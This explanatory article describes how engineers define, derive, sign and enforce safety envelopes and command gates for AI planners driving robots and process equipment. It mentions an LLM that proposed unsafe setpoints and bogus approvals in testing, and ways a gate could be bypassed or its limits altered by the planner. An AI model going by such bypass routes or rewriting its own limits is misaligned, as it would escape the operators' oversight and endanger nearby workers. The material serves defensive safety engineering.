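# Safety envelopes for AI systems that command robots and industrial equipment: registering the limits and checking the operating state

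## What a registered safety envelope is

A safety envelope is the set of states and commands within which engineers have judged a machine or process safe to run. The definition includes both because whether a command is safe can depend on the machine's state. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" sent to a machine with a light curtain, a protective sensor that detects when something crosses its beams. The command is allowable while the curtain is clear, provided that the machine's other safety conditions hold. It is forbidden while a hand or a box blocks the beams, because the speed must then be zero.

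A machine like this is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment and processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples. Operators have long commanded such equipment through buttons, screens and fixed programs, and learned models can now command it too. In a 2025 project cited by Taukoor and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues used a large language model (LLM) to change values on a spray-coating machine. Their design had no safety check between the model and the controller, although they noted that one could be added.

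A registered safety envelope is a set of limits that engineers have written down for one particular installation and a responsible person has approved. A program can check AI-driven commands against these limits. An AI-driven command is a request from a learned model or software agent to change a machine's state.

### States, commands and registration

The operating state consists of the equipment's current mode, measured values, guards and faults, and the people near it. The envelope is a set of pairs (*s*, *c*), where *s* is an operating state and *c* is a command.

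The envelope has to record combinations of states and commands, because a state and a command that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. A machine at rest with a blocked light curtain is in a safe state, since that is how a worker loads it, and a speed of 100 RPM is well within what the machine can do. Separate lists of safe states and safe commands would be simpler, but they would allow a command to run at 100 RPM while the curtain is blocked, which is dangerous.

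Registration gives such a set an approved version, an owner and a link to one installation. The approved version ensures that all people and programs work from the same limits, and it lets an investigator find out later which limits applied on a given day. The owner answers for the limits and decides whether they may change. The link to one installation matters because the same model of robot may need a lower speed in a cell where the fence stands closer to the arm. A manufacturer's data sheet describes what the product can do but doesn't include the position of the fence.

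The phrase "registered safety envelope" has no agreed standard definition. It joins practices that different industries know by different names:

- Safe operating limits, in the process industries, are the upper and lower bounds on values such as temperature, pressure and level.
- Operational limits and conditions, at nuclear plants, are the approved rules on measured values, equipment and staffing for safe operation.
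- The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an autonomous system is designed to operate, for example daylight and dry roads for a vehicle.
- A robot's safety configuration is the group of settings in its safety controller that cap such things as speed, force and reach.

The closest official equivalent is used for particle accelerators. The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Safety of Accelerators* (2026) requires most larger accelerators in the department's programmes to have an "Accelerator Safety Envelope", a documented set of verifiable requirements, bounding conditions and essential controls. The department must approve the envelope and every update to it, and staff must immediately end any activity that violates it. Jefferson Lab's *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025), a draft of the document's tenth revision, applies to two named accelerators.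 Its examples of violations include running the beam with shielding out of place or with too few qualified operators. An envelope can therefore contain conditions on people and barriers as well as numerical limits.

Some engineers use "safety envelope" to mean a boundary that moves. In Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*, Amir Sharif, founder of 3Laws, argues that fixed cages become a bottleneck when robots continually change tasks, and that a virtual cage, updated by software in real time, should replace them. This approach can be compatible with registration. Engineers can register a rule, such as a maximum speed for each distance between the robot and the nearest person, and have software calculate the current maximum from it. The boundary then moves under a fixed, approved rule. If the software is also allowed to rewrite the rule, nobody has approved the limits it enforces.

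### Two running examples

The later steps use two invented installations as examples. One is an assembly cell where a robot arm takes parts from a conveyor and a worker loads the conveyor through an opening with a light curtain. The other is a heated mixing tank for liquid batches. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Robot assembly cell | Heated mixing tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light curtain, door switch, conveyor speed sensor, robot joint sensors | Temperature probe, level gauge, mixer speed sensor |
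| Actuators | Conveyor motor, robot joint motors, gripper | Heater, inlet valve, outlet valve, mixer motor |
| Limits on commands | Conveyor speed from 0 to 500 RPM | Temperature setpoint from 20 to 80 °C; mixer speed from 0 to 400 RPM |
| Interlocks | Conveyor and robot stand still while something blocks the curtain or the door is open | Inlet valve stays shut at 95% level or above; heater stays off at 90 °C or above; heater and mixer stay off below 10% level |
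| Safety function | A safety controller stops the motors when something breaks the curtain's beams or someone presses the emergency stop | A separate temperature switch cuts power to the heater at 95 °C |
| AI planner | A model that reads camera images and a written work order, then requests conveyor speeds and robot movements | An LLM agent that reads the recipe and batch history, then requests temperatures, valve positions and mixer speeds |

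An interlock is a rule in the controller or hardware that prevents an action while a stated condition is unsafe. The tank's interlocks are modeled on the rules Taukoor and colleagues wrote for their own mixing tank. In their test set, "open inlet valve for filling" is allowed when the tank is 50 percent full and forbidden at 96 percent. "Switch the heater on" is allowed at 40 °C and forbidden at 92 °C.

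### The path of a command

Suppose that the planner in the robot cell has processed a work order and requests a conveyor speed of 100 RPM. At this point the request is only text. Software turns it into a write, which names a device, a variable on that device and a new value. Das (2026), in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, follows the rest of the route: the write travels over an industrial protocol to a controller, and the controller brings about the physical change. (Das's document is an individual proposal in the Internet-Draft series, and no standards body has adopted it.)

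In the robot cell, that controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs in a repeating scan. On each scan it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs that drive its actuators. The actuator at the end of the path is the motor that turns the conveyor.

The command gate stands between the planner and the PLC. It compares each write with the registered envelope and allows or blocks it. If the gate cannot complete a check, it blocks the write. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends a gateway between the computer that hosts the agent and the control system, so that a change to the agent's code cannot lift the restriction. The paper also notes that a program that connects directly to the control system bypasses the restriction unless the common control layer or the device's firmware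 also enforces it.

The safety function is separate from this whole path and from normal control. It brings the equipment to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is controlled, or holds it there. For the robot cell, the safe state is standstill. A complete stop could be the wrong choice for the tank, because a stopped mixer would leave hot liquid near the heating element, while a mixer that keeps turning with the heater off spreads that liquid through the batch. Engineers set a target, called the safety integrity level (SIL), for how often a safety function may fail.

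*Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, requires this separation. It proposes a scheme for checking an agent's authority and forbids letting that check delay a safety function. An emergency shutdown must still work when every network and authorisation server is unreachable. In the robot cell, the light curtain's signal goes to the safety controller, which stops the motors whatever the gate or the planner is doing.

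This arrangement stays the same even when the planner can recognise danger. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models that can detect people entering their operating area and are designed to stop work in response. The company adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It may well prevent accidents, but a safety engineer cannot rely on it in place of the curtain.

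Das argues that the gate is needed even though the safety function works without it, because most harmful writes never trip a safety system. In the tank example, a temperature setpoint of 88 °C exceeds the registered limit of 80 °C, but the liquid would never reach the 90 °C interlock or the 95 °C switch. Without a gate, nothing in the installation would block the command. Whether 88 °C does any harm depends on what is in the tank, so the limit has to come from a hazard analysis and cannot simply be copied from the trip point.

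### Three questions about one command

A gate has to settle three questions before it lets a command through. May this agent give the command? Does the command lie within the limits? Does the present state permit it? With *a* for the agent, the decision is:

allow(*a*, *c*, *s*) = authority(*a*, *c*) AND limits(*c*) AND interlocks(*c*, *s*)

Each check uses different information, so passing one cannot substitute for passing the others. The envelope supplies the limits and interlocks, while a separate record of who may command what determines authority.

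A command can come from a genuine sender and still contain the wrong number. Under Morrison's scheme, a command that changes the equipment carries the agent's identity, the person or organisation it acts for, their consent to this action on this piece of equipment, and an audit record. High-consequence actions also need proof that a human approved them. The robot cell's planner could still hold valid permission to set the conveyor speed and request 800 RPM, which is above the limit of 500. Das lists a similar failure, in which someone authorises a value of 80.0 and the system sends 800.0.

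A command within the limits can still come from the wrong sender. If the mixing tank's agent requests 100 RPM from the robot cell's conveyor, a range check will pass the command because it doesn't check which agent sent it. The gate should refuse the command, whether someone connected the agent to the wrong device or an attacker took it over.

A command can be unacceptable even when the state is favourable. When the light curtain is clear and the door is shut, the cell's interlocks allow the conveyor to run at 800 RPM as well as at 100, because the interlock rule covers only the curtain and the door and sets no maximum speed. The opening example is the reverse case, in which the right agent requests an ordinary speed while a worker's arm is in the light curtain.

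At least one design for a real installation includes all three checks. The *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for staff who run a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The assistant would begin with read-only access. Later it could propose a small set of procedures that staff had approved in advance, each with bounded parameters. A user would need the right role to trigger a procedure, and an operator would have to confirm it after seeing the exact operations. The command service would then check the procedure's preconditions against the current state of the equipment and block the procedure if, for example, there was a conflicting alarm. Because this is a plan, it shows that the checks can fit into one design but not how well they would work in use.

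There is also a theoretical argument for keeping the checks distinct. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) observes that the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with policy before it has any sensor data. It needs an estimate of the present state to tell whether the surroundings lie within the ODD, which the paper defines as a certified subset of possible world states. It can check the motion itself only while the machine moves. This division differs a little from the three questions here because it treats control during motion as a separate stage. The paper concludes from this division that no single guardrail can certify everything, but it accepts that one component could contain all three stages. The argument therefore requires separate checks at the right times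 and does not settle how many components engineers should build.

### Why a learned planner needs explicit limits

Conventional automation can often leave part of its envelope unstated. If a program contains only the speeds 50, 100 and 150 RPM, it will not command the conveyor to run at 800, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the program. DARPA, the US defence research agency, contrasts earlier autonomous systems, designed for narrow and precise operating conditions, with robots that take complex tasks in natural language and carry them out in open environments. A learned planner can produce any value that its interface accepts, so the limits that used to be implicit in the program must be stated separately, in a form that a gate can apply.

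The planner also doesn't always produce the same value. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, say in joint guidance that engineers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same input can produce different outputs. A hundred acceptable answers in testing are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be acceptable. The agencies conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

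An unguarded model may filter out few unsafe requests. Taukoor and colleagues asked a small language model to translate operators' requests into controller changes. It proposed changes for 123 of the 132 requests that were out of range, sought to bypass a protection or claimed an approval without evidence. Adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests stopped 23 of the 30 out-of-range proposals but had no effect on the ten unsupported claims of approval. The test set was small, the researchers wrote it, and no machine carried out the commands, so the figures can't be used to estimate failure rates in a factory. But they show that an instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute for a range check, which would have caught all the out-of-range values.

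Response time is another difficulty. Das puts industrial control loops at milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, while an LLM may take a second or more to answer. In that second, a control task that runs every 10 milliseconds runs a hundred times, and a worker could reach through the light curtain. The LLM's command can therefore be stale, meaning that it was allowable when the planner chose it but no longer is when it takes effect.

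The planner may also never receive the machine's state. If its input is only the text "set machine speed to 100 RPM", that input is identical whether the curtain is clear or blocked. Any fixed rule that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Random guessing gets one of the two right on average. A more capable model has the same limit, because its input still lacks the state. None of the four models that Taukoor and colleagues tested could reliably tell such pairs apart without the state. The gate needs the curtain's current signal from a source that engineers have validated, and a statement in the command that the area is clear does not count as one.

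## Deriving the limits from hazards

Engineers derive a limit such as the mixing tank's 80 °C setpoint limit by working out how the equipment could cause harm, then calculating how early something has to act to prevent it. Two methods for identifying the possible harm are hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which suit the tank, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which suits the robot cell. However, an installation with an AI planner usually benefits from both.

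### Finding the hazards

In a HAZOP, a team of people who know the plant goes through it section by section. They take a property such as temperature, level or flow and combine it with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation. The team writes down what could cause it, what would follow, what already protects against it and what still needs doing. One row for the tank could look like this:

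| Entry | Mixing tank, heating step |
|---|---|
| Deviation | More temperature |
| Causes | Setpoint too high; heater relay stuck on; temperature probe reads low; too little liquid for the heater's power |
| Consequence | Above 95 °C the liquid decomposes and gives off a harmful vapour |
| Existing protection | Heater interlock; separate temperature switch |
| Action | Calculate the switch setting from 95 °C; limit the setpoint; check that the switch has its own probe |

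The tank's other temperature limits are derived from the number in this row. The row also shows why the tank needs a safety function as well as a limit on commands. A command gate can block a setpoint that is too high, but a stuck relay or a faulty probe can overheat the tank even when every command is normal.

In STPA, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which person or component controls what. They then consider how each control action could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give one that causes a hazard, give one at the wrong time, or keep one going for too long. In the robot cell, one unsafe control action is "the planner requests a conveyor speed of 100 RPM while a worker's arm is in the light curtain". The analysts then look for causes, such as a camera image that was a second old when the planner used it. The resulting requirement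 is the light-curtain interlock that the cell already has.

The camera, planner and conveyor all work as designed in this example. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes similar cases from an STPA of warehouse robots at Amazon. In one scenario, 50 robots operate in a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any individual failure. At the robots' top speed of 2 m/s, the extra delay adds about 0.3 m of travel before braking starts. The paper's framework was still in development and its pilot had not begun, so the scenarios illustrate the kind of cause STPA can find, but not how common it is.

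Neither HAZOP nor STPA calculates the limit, and each tends to miss certain hazards. A HAZOP team could miss the old camera image because the conveyor speed, the robot's position and the curtain signal all have normal values. STPA could miss heat from an unexpected reaction in the tank because no controller commanded the reaction. A skilled team can overcome these tendencies. Negri argues that two of the nine unsafe control actions in the study would be hard to find with failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through components one at a time, but the study didn't compare STPA with HAZOP.

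### From the safety limit to the trip

Process engineers usually arrange limits as a ladder, so that milder responses come first. With the settings derived below, the tank's ladder is:

| Level | Temperature | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 20 to 80 °C | The agent may choose any setpoint |
| Alarm | 83 °C | An operator receives a warning and can correct the problem |
| Trip | 88 °C | The separate switch cuts power to the heater |
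| Safety limit | 95 °C | Decomposition begins above this temperature |

The trip has to come well below the safety limit because the liquid keeps getting hotter after the probe reaches the trip setting. Suppose that the heater can warm the liquid by 2 °C a minute and the probe, which sits in a steel sleeve, runs 1.5 minutes behind. The reading is then 3 °C too low. After the switch cuts the power, the hot heating element raises the liquid by another 3 °C. The probe itself can be wrong by 1 °C. The calculation is:

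trip = 95 − (2 × 1.5) − 3 − 1 = 88 °C

The tank's original settings fail this test because the switch cut the heater at 95 °C, which is the safety limit. At a reading of 95 °C, the liquid could already be at 99 °C, and residual heat could take it to 102 °C. The engineers must therefore lower the switch setting to 88 °C. The heater interlock at 90 °C would then act too late to be useful, so they lower it as well, for example to 85 °C. The 88 °C setting leaves no margin if one of the allowances is too small.

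An alarm protects the tank only if someone has time to respond. At 2 °C a minute, the reading rises from 83 to 88 °C in two and a half minutes. If the operator needs ten minutes to reach the tank, the alarm would have to sound at 68 °C and would then go off during every hot batch. In that case, the engineers should slow the heating or stop counting the alarm as protection.

The limit on the agent's setpoint comes last. If normal control can overshoot by 2 °C, a setpoint of 80 °C can produce a peak of 82 °C, just below the alarm. A higher setpoint might do no harm on most days, but it would use up the margin that the alarm and the trip need.

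### The distance between a robot and a person

A robot cell needs a limit on distance, as the tank needs one on temperature. If the cell's owner replaces part of the fence with a laser scanner that detects people approaching, the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot system.

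The distance comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reproduces its formula:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

- *S*h is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the robot stops.
- *S*r is the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake.
- *S*s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
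- *C* is how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*d and *Z*r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

The calculation is now part of the main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) puts it in Annex L, which is normative, meaning binding. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace the formulas from clause 5.5.4 of the technical specification to this annex, with the related requirements in clause 5.14.5. ISO still publishes the 2016 specification but has marked it for revision. Engineers who design a new cell should therefore take the exact terms from Annex L.

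The example assumes the person walks at 1.6 m/s, as is usual when no sensor measures their speed. The robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop. The allowances *C*, *Z*d and *Z*r add up to 0.2 m. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with an AI model that takes one second to detect the person before the system can react.

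| Contribution | Laser scanner only | One-second AI model in the detection path |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m | 1.6 × (1.1 + 0.4) = 2.4 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m | 1.0 × 1.1 = 1.1 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Allowances | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Separation distance | **1.3 m** | **3.9 m** |

The extra second triples the distance because the person and the robot both keep moving during it. Slowing the robot only partly helps, because the person alone covers 1.6 m in that second. For comparison, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a minimum of about 0.8 m for a small robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s.

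A slow model should therefore stay out of the detection path, the chain that runs from the sensor to the brakes. The cell's planner can take a second to choose the next movement because this delays production but not a stop. A camera model can also slow the robot early when it detects someone in the distance. The cell must still be safe if that model produces no output, so the engineers calculate the separation distance from the scanner's response time.

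Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested models that locate people or individual body parts in camera images, so that the robot slows only as much as necessary. This reduced cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. To measure the delay, they had the robot's controller flash a lamp and timed how long the robot took to slow down. Delays were longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. The processing time for one image therefore understates the delay to expect if a faster model replaced the scanner.

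Bricher and Müller measured each model for only 300 seconds, so the longest delay they recorded can be shorter than the longest possible delay. They note that functional safety standards require the worst case, including the effects of hardware faults, and they describe their system as a feasibility study that is not certified or ready to deploy. Engineers also need evidence about missed detections, however fast the model is, because the separation formula has no term for a person the model fails to detect.

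One of Negri's requirements is that the robot issues a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all of them. The separation distance has to allow for 150 milliseconds, because up to one in twenty commands may take longer than 100. If the robot moves at 2 m/s and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, they get 0.18 m closer in the additional 50 milliseconds.

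### When contact is allowed

Some tasks bring people and robots too close together to maintain a separation distance. Engineers can then allow contact but limit its force and pressure. ISO distinguishes transient contact, where the robot hits a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, where the robot can clamp the body part against something and may keep pressing. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 gives limits for both kinds of contact for 29 body regions.

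A robot's controller needs a speed, so engineers have to convert the force limit. They can treat the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. The energy of the impact depends on the speed and on the masses of the robot and the body part, *m*r and *m*h. Setting that energy equal to what the spring stores at the maximum force gives the formula in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025):

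*v*max = (*F*max / √*k*) × √(1/*m*r + 1/*m*h)

With an illustrative force limit of 150 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, a moving robot mass of 10 kg and a body mass of 40 kg, the maximum speed is about 0.34 m/s. If a heavier tool and part raise the robot's moving mass to 20 kg, the maximum drops to about 0.26 m/s, because the contact force at the old speed would now exceed 150 N.

Pressure needs its own check because it depends on the area of contact. A force of 150 N over 10 square centimetres produces 15 N per square centimetre. The same force over one square centimetre produces ten times as much. The spring formula also applies only when the body part can recoil, so it isn't enough for a clamped hand. The 2025 standard requires integrators, the companies that build robots into working cells, to measure force and pressure in contact events. Hartmann and colleagues expect faster applications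 to keep using separation monitoring or fences, since contact limits often make the robot too slow.

### Limits that depend on each other

A limit is valid only under the conditions assumed in its calculation. In the robot cell, these include the mode, the tool and the payload (the weight the arm carries). During production, the robot may move at 1.0 m/s while people keep their distance. When a technician works beside it to teach it a new movement, the engineers can require the reduced speed in ISO 10218-2:2025, at most 0.25 m/s. The envelope should record a speed for each mode, and the planner must not be able to change the mode just to get the higher speed.

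Payload affects separation as well as contact. If a heavier part lengthens the robot's stopping time from 0.4 to 0.6 s and its braking distance from 0.2 to 0.3 m, the separation distance rises from 1.3 to 1.72 m. An integrator who uses only the stopping data for an empty gripper will make the field too small. For robots without functions that limit stopping time or distance, the 2025 edition of the companion standard for manufacturers requires stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, payload and arm extension.

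The tank's temperature trip depends on the liquid level. Suppose the heater at full power warms a half-full tank by 2 °C a minute. When the tank is a quarter full, the same power heats half as much liquid, so the temperature rises about twice as fast. The allowances for sensor delay and residual heat both double to 6 °C, so the trip would have to be set at 82 °C.

A combined limit on heater power and level works better than registering 82 °C for every batch, because a trip at 82 °C would coincide with the normal overshoot from a setpoint of 80 °C. Engineers can cap heater power at 2% for every 1% of level, up to full power at 50% level. A quarter-full tank may then use up to half power, which brings the heating rate back to about 2 °C a minute. Separate limits on level and power could not vary the power cap with the level.

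The rate of warming also needs a limit, because the trip at 88 °C is early enough only if the liquid warms by no more than 2 °C a minute. If it warms faster than that at 60 °C, the temperature is still in the normal range, but the trip no longer leaves enough margin. The controller should then cut the heater power without waiting for the alarm.

### Fixed or recalculated limits

The separation distance of 1.3 m applies when the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking strength, the robot needs only 0.2 seconds and 0.05 m to stop, and the separation distance falls to 0.78 m. A fixed limit of 1.3 m is about half a metre more than the robot needs at the lower speed. ISO allows the separation distance to be fixed or variable, so software could recalculate it as the robot changes speed. Software can also solve the formula for speed, as in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning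 with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), to find the fastest permitted movement at the current distance.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, cite work by Scalera and colleagues in which recalculated zones cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static use of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method. Bajrami and colleagues caution that researchers have typically tested such methods in simulation or with a single arm in a laboratory, where a well-placed sensor already gives the system the person's position. The reductions are likely to be smaller on a factory floor, where machines and other workers block the view.

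Recalculated limits are harder to verify than fixed ones. An assessor can check a fixed field by putting a test object into it and measuring the stop at the highest speed and payload, but a recalculated field requires evidence that the software gives a safe result for every combination of distance, speed, direction and payload. The sensor that measures the person's speed also becomes part of the safety function. If the software uses a speed of zero for a person who is standing still, the separation distance in the example shrinks from 1.3 to 0.5 m, which is too short as soon as the person starts to walk.

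Sharif's article in Robotics 24/7 gives another reason for recalculation. AI-driven robots don't repeat the same trajectories, so engineers can no longer document the worst case in the traditional way. His company, 3Laws, has a commercial interest in replacing that method, but the difficulty is real. It can also be a reason to use a fixed limit, because a field calculated for the robot's maximum speed and payload covers any path the planner chooses, provided that the safety controller enforces the speed and the robot stays within its permitted space. Sharif himself wants the safety architecture to behave predictably when AI perception fails, which is easier to achieve with a simple formula and validated sensors than with a learned model.

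As a middle course, software can propose a better fixed limit and an engineer can decide whether to use it. Bajrami and colleagues recorded people's movements around two working cells over several shifts. A learned model tracked the people and distinguished those working at the cell from those passing by. Software then replayed the movements against several possible protective fields and counted the stops each would have caused. A large field causes more stops, while a small one forces the robot to move more slowly, so the software looked for the field that lost the least time.

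In one cell, the proposed safety distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. This is weak evidence, because there were only two cells and confidentiality agreements prevented full publication of the data. The safety argument doesn't depend on the productivity figure, because each candidate field had to satisfy the separation formula before the software compared it with the others. Tracking errors could lead to an inefficient field, but not one too small for the robot's speed. A safety engineer still had to review and test the field before anyone used it.

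For most cells, a fixed limit or a small set of tested limits for different modes is the better starting point. Continuous recalculation makes sense when fixed limits waste enough space or time to justify the additional validation. Even then, a simple rule is useful because an assessor can understand it during acceptance tests. Bajrami and colleagues, for example, modelled cells where the robot stops inside the protective field and its permitted speed rises linearly across the surrounding warning field.

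### Common errors

Delays are easy to leave out of the calculation because each may be short. The reaction time in the separation formula has to include the scanner's response, the PLC's cycle, the time the brakes take to engage, and any delay from a camera or network connection. If the robot travels further in a stop test than the calculation predicts, a delay may have been left out. The same applies if the tank's temperature keeps rising after a test trip by more than the allowance for residual heat. The calculation also needs rechecking if someone adds a component to the detection path and the registered distance stays the same.

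Engineers can catch some errors before any test by checking the stopping distance against the speed and stopping time. Under steady braking, the distance is half the speed multiplied by the time. The robot cell's figures pass this check, since half of 1.0 m/s times 0.4 seconds is 0.2 m. A worked example in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) has a robot at 5 m/s that stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 m, but steady braking would take 0.25 m. The resulting separation distance of 0.236 m is therefore about 0.2 m too short, unless the robot brakes far harder at the start of the stop than at the end.

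A change of payload or tool can invalidate a limit even if nobody has edited the limit. The signs are a difference between the payload in the robot's settings and the weight in the gripper, or longer stops since a tool change. A longer tool also brings the hazardous point closer to people. If the robot's settings still describe the old tool, the software will measure the distance from the wrong place.

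The most serious error is to let a model propose the limits that are meant to bind it. Suppose that the tank's agent reads the batch history, finds no accidents and recommends raising the setpoint limit from 80 to 86 °C. The history can't support this, because no batch has run at 86 °C. With the usual overshoot of 2 °C, the new setpoint would also take the tank to its trip temperature. One warning sign is that the limits keep moving towards values the gate recently refused. Another is a limit supported only by the model's explanation, with no hazard or calculation. An agent's suggestion can be a reason to redo the analysis, but the new limit has to come from that analysis, and a responsible person has to approve it.

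## Recording, approving and changing the envelope

The record below lists the limits for the robot cell with the laser scanner and the conditions those limits depend on. Its serial numbers, dates and maximum signal ages are illustrative.

| Entry | Version 7 of the record |
|---|---|
| Asset | Robot cell 3; robot arm R-20417; conveyor C-0932 |
| Controllers | Robot firmware 4.2; safety controller firmware 2.1; PLC program 31 |
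| Safety settings | Robot safety configuration, checksum 9C41; scanner configuration, checksum 52E8 |
| Tool and payload | Gripper G1, 2 kg; parts up to 3 kg |
| AI model | Planner 2.3 with prompt version 14 |
| Permitted commands | Set conveyor speed; move robot to a named position; open or close gripper |
| Limits | Conveyor: 0 to 500 RPM. Robot: up to 1.0 m/s in production, 0.25 m/s in teaching. Separation distance: 1.3 m |
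| Modes | Production: the planner may send every permitted command. Teaching and maintenance: it may send none |
| Required signals and maximum age | Light curtain, door and scanner: 50 ms. Mode, conveyor speed and robot speed: 100 ms |
| Response to a breach | Command outside the limits: the gate refuses and logs it. Signal missing or too old: the gate refuses every command. Curtain blocked, door open or person too close: the safety controller stops the robot and conveyor |
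| Evidence | Hazard analysis HA-12; stop test of 3 March 2026; planner test PT-9 |
| People | Written by the cell engineer; approved by the plant's safety engineer on 5 March 2026 |
| Expiry | 5 March 2027, or earlier if any item above changes |

Every limit needs a unit because equipment from different suppliers uses different units. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for the safety software in ABB's robots, gives the maximum speed in manual mode as 250 mm/s, or 0.25 m/s. If an engineer copied 250 into a gate that works in metres per second, the gate would allow a request for 1.0 m/s, four times the limit.

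The record includes the model version even though the speed limits don't depend on it. The safety engineer approved the cell partly because of a test of planner 2.3, and that test is weaker evidence about planner 2.4.

The expiry date accounts for gradual changes that nobody makes deliberately, such as wear in the robot's brakes. Once the record expires, the gate should refuse AI-driven commands until someone repeats the stop test and renews the approval. The safety controller must keep enforcing its own limits after that date because people may still be working near the robot.

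### Who may write, approve and read

In the robot cell, the cell engineer writes the record and a separate safety engineer approves it. Operators, maintenance staff and the command gate need only read access. The planner can also have read access, which may reduce the number of requests the gate refuses. However, the planner's account must not be able to edit the record, approve a version or choose which version the gate loads. The same restriction should apply to any coding agent that maintains the gate's software or the PLC program, because an agent with access to those files could remove a limit without sending a command to the machine.

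ABB's software separates some of these rights. Anyone may draft or view a safety configuration, but only a user with a particular permission may load it onto the controller. A safety technician tests the configuration, signs a report and then marks the configuration as validated. Next, the person responsible for safety locks it, which requires a different permission. ABB advises plants to give ordinary operators neither permission.

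The software allows independent approval but does not guarantee it, because a plant could give both permissions to one person. A robot can also run in automatic mode with its configuration unlocked, and it only displays a warning. A plant that wants a stricter rule can have the gate refuse the planner's commands until the configuration matches the approved record.

### What a checksum can show

A checksum is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. If someone edits the file, the code normally changes. Suppose a very simple checksum adds up the numbers in three of the robot cell's limits: 500 RPM for the conveyor, 1,000 mm/s for the robot and 1,300 mm for the separation distance. The total is 2,800. If someone raises the conveyor limit to 800 RPM, the total becomes 3,100, which shows that the file has changed.

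If the same person also cuts the separation distance to 1,000 mm, the total returns to 2,800, and checking it misses both dangerous changes. Engineers can prevent this with a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can practically construct a different file with the same code.

Someone who can replace both the file and its stored hash can defeat a hash check, so the hash also needs a digital signature. When the safety engineer approves version 7, software calculates the file's hash and signs it with the engineer's private key. The gate has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. Each time the gate loads the file, it recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature. If the check fails, the gate refuses all AI-driven commands. The signature protects the file only while the private key stays secret, so that key has to be kept off any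 computer the planner can reach.

ABB uses a signed report for a similar purpose. The report lists the installation's safety parameters and their checksum, and a technician compares this checksum with the one on the robot's handheld panel. A robot program can also read the checksum, so a plant could have the gate make the same comparison at every start. If anyone edits a configuration file outside ABB's own tool, the file becomes invalid and the robot cannot run with it.

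### What a checksum cannot show

A correct signature is not evidence that 1.3 m is far enough. If the engineer calculated the distance with stopping data for an empty gripper, the field is too small even though it is signed. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that hazards can remain if the settings differ from those needed for risk reduction.

Only tests can show that the settings work. ABB has technicians command a speed slightly above the configured limit and confirm that the safety function reacts. They also move the tool across the border of each zone at two or more points on every side. ABB recommends doing this at the highest permitted speed, which shows whether the robot can stop within the margin.

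A checksum also covers only the settings used to compute it. According to a reply in the Universal Robots user forum thread *Get safety configuration unique identifier via script*, the robot's checksum does not include the settings of external devices. In the example cell, someone could shrink the scanner's field from 1.3 to 0.8 m without changing the robot's checksum, so the record has a separate checksum for the scanner.

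Physical changes to a robot or its cell may leave every file unchanged, so a checksum can still match after maintenance even if the safety configuration no longer suits the equipment. ABB requires the person responsible for safety to reconsider the configuration when someone replaces the tool or any part of the robot, or rebuilds the cell in any way.

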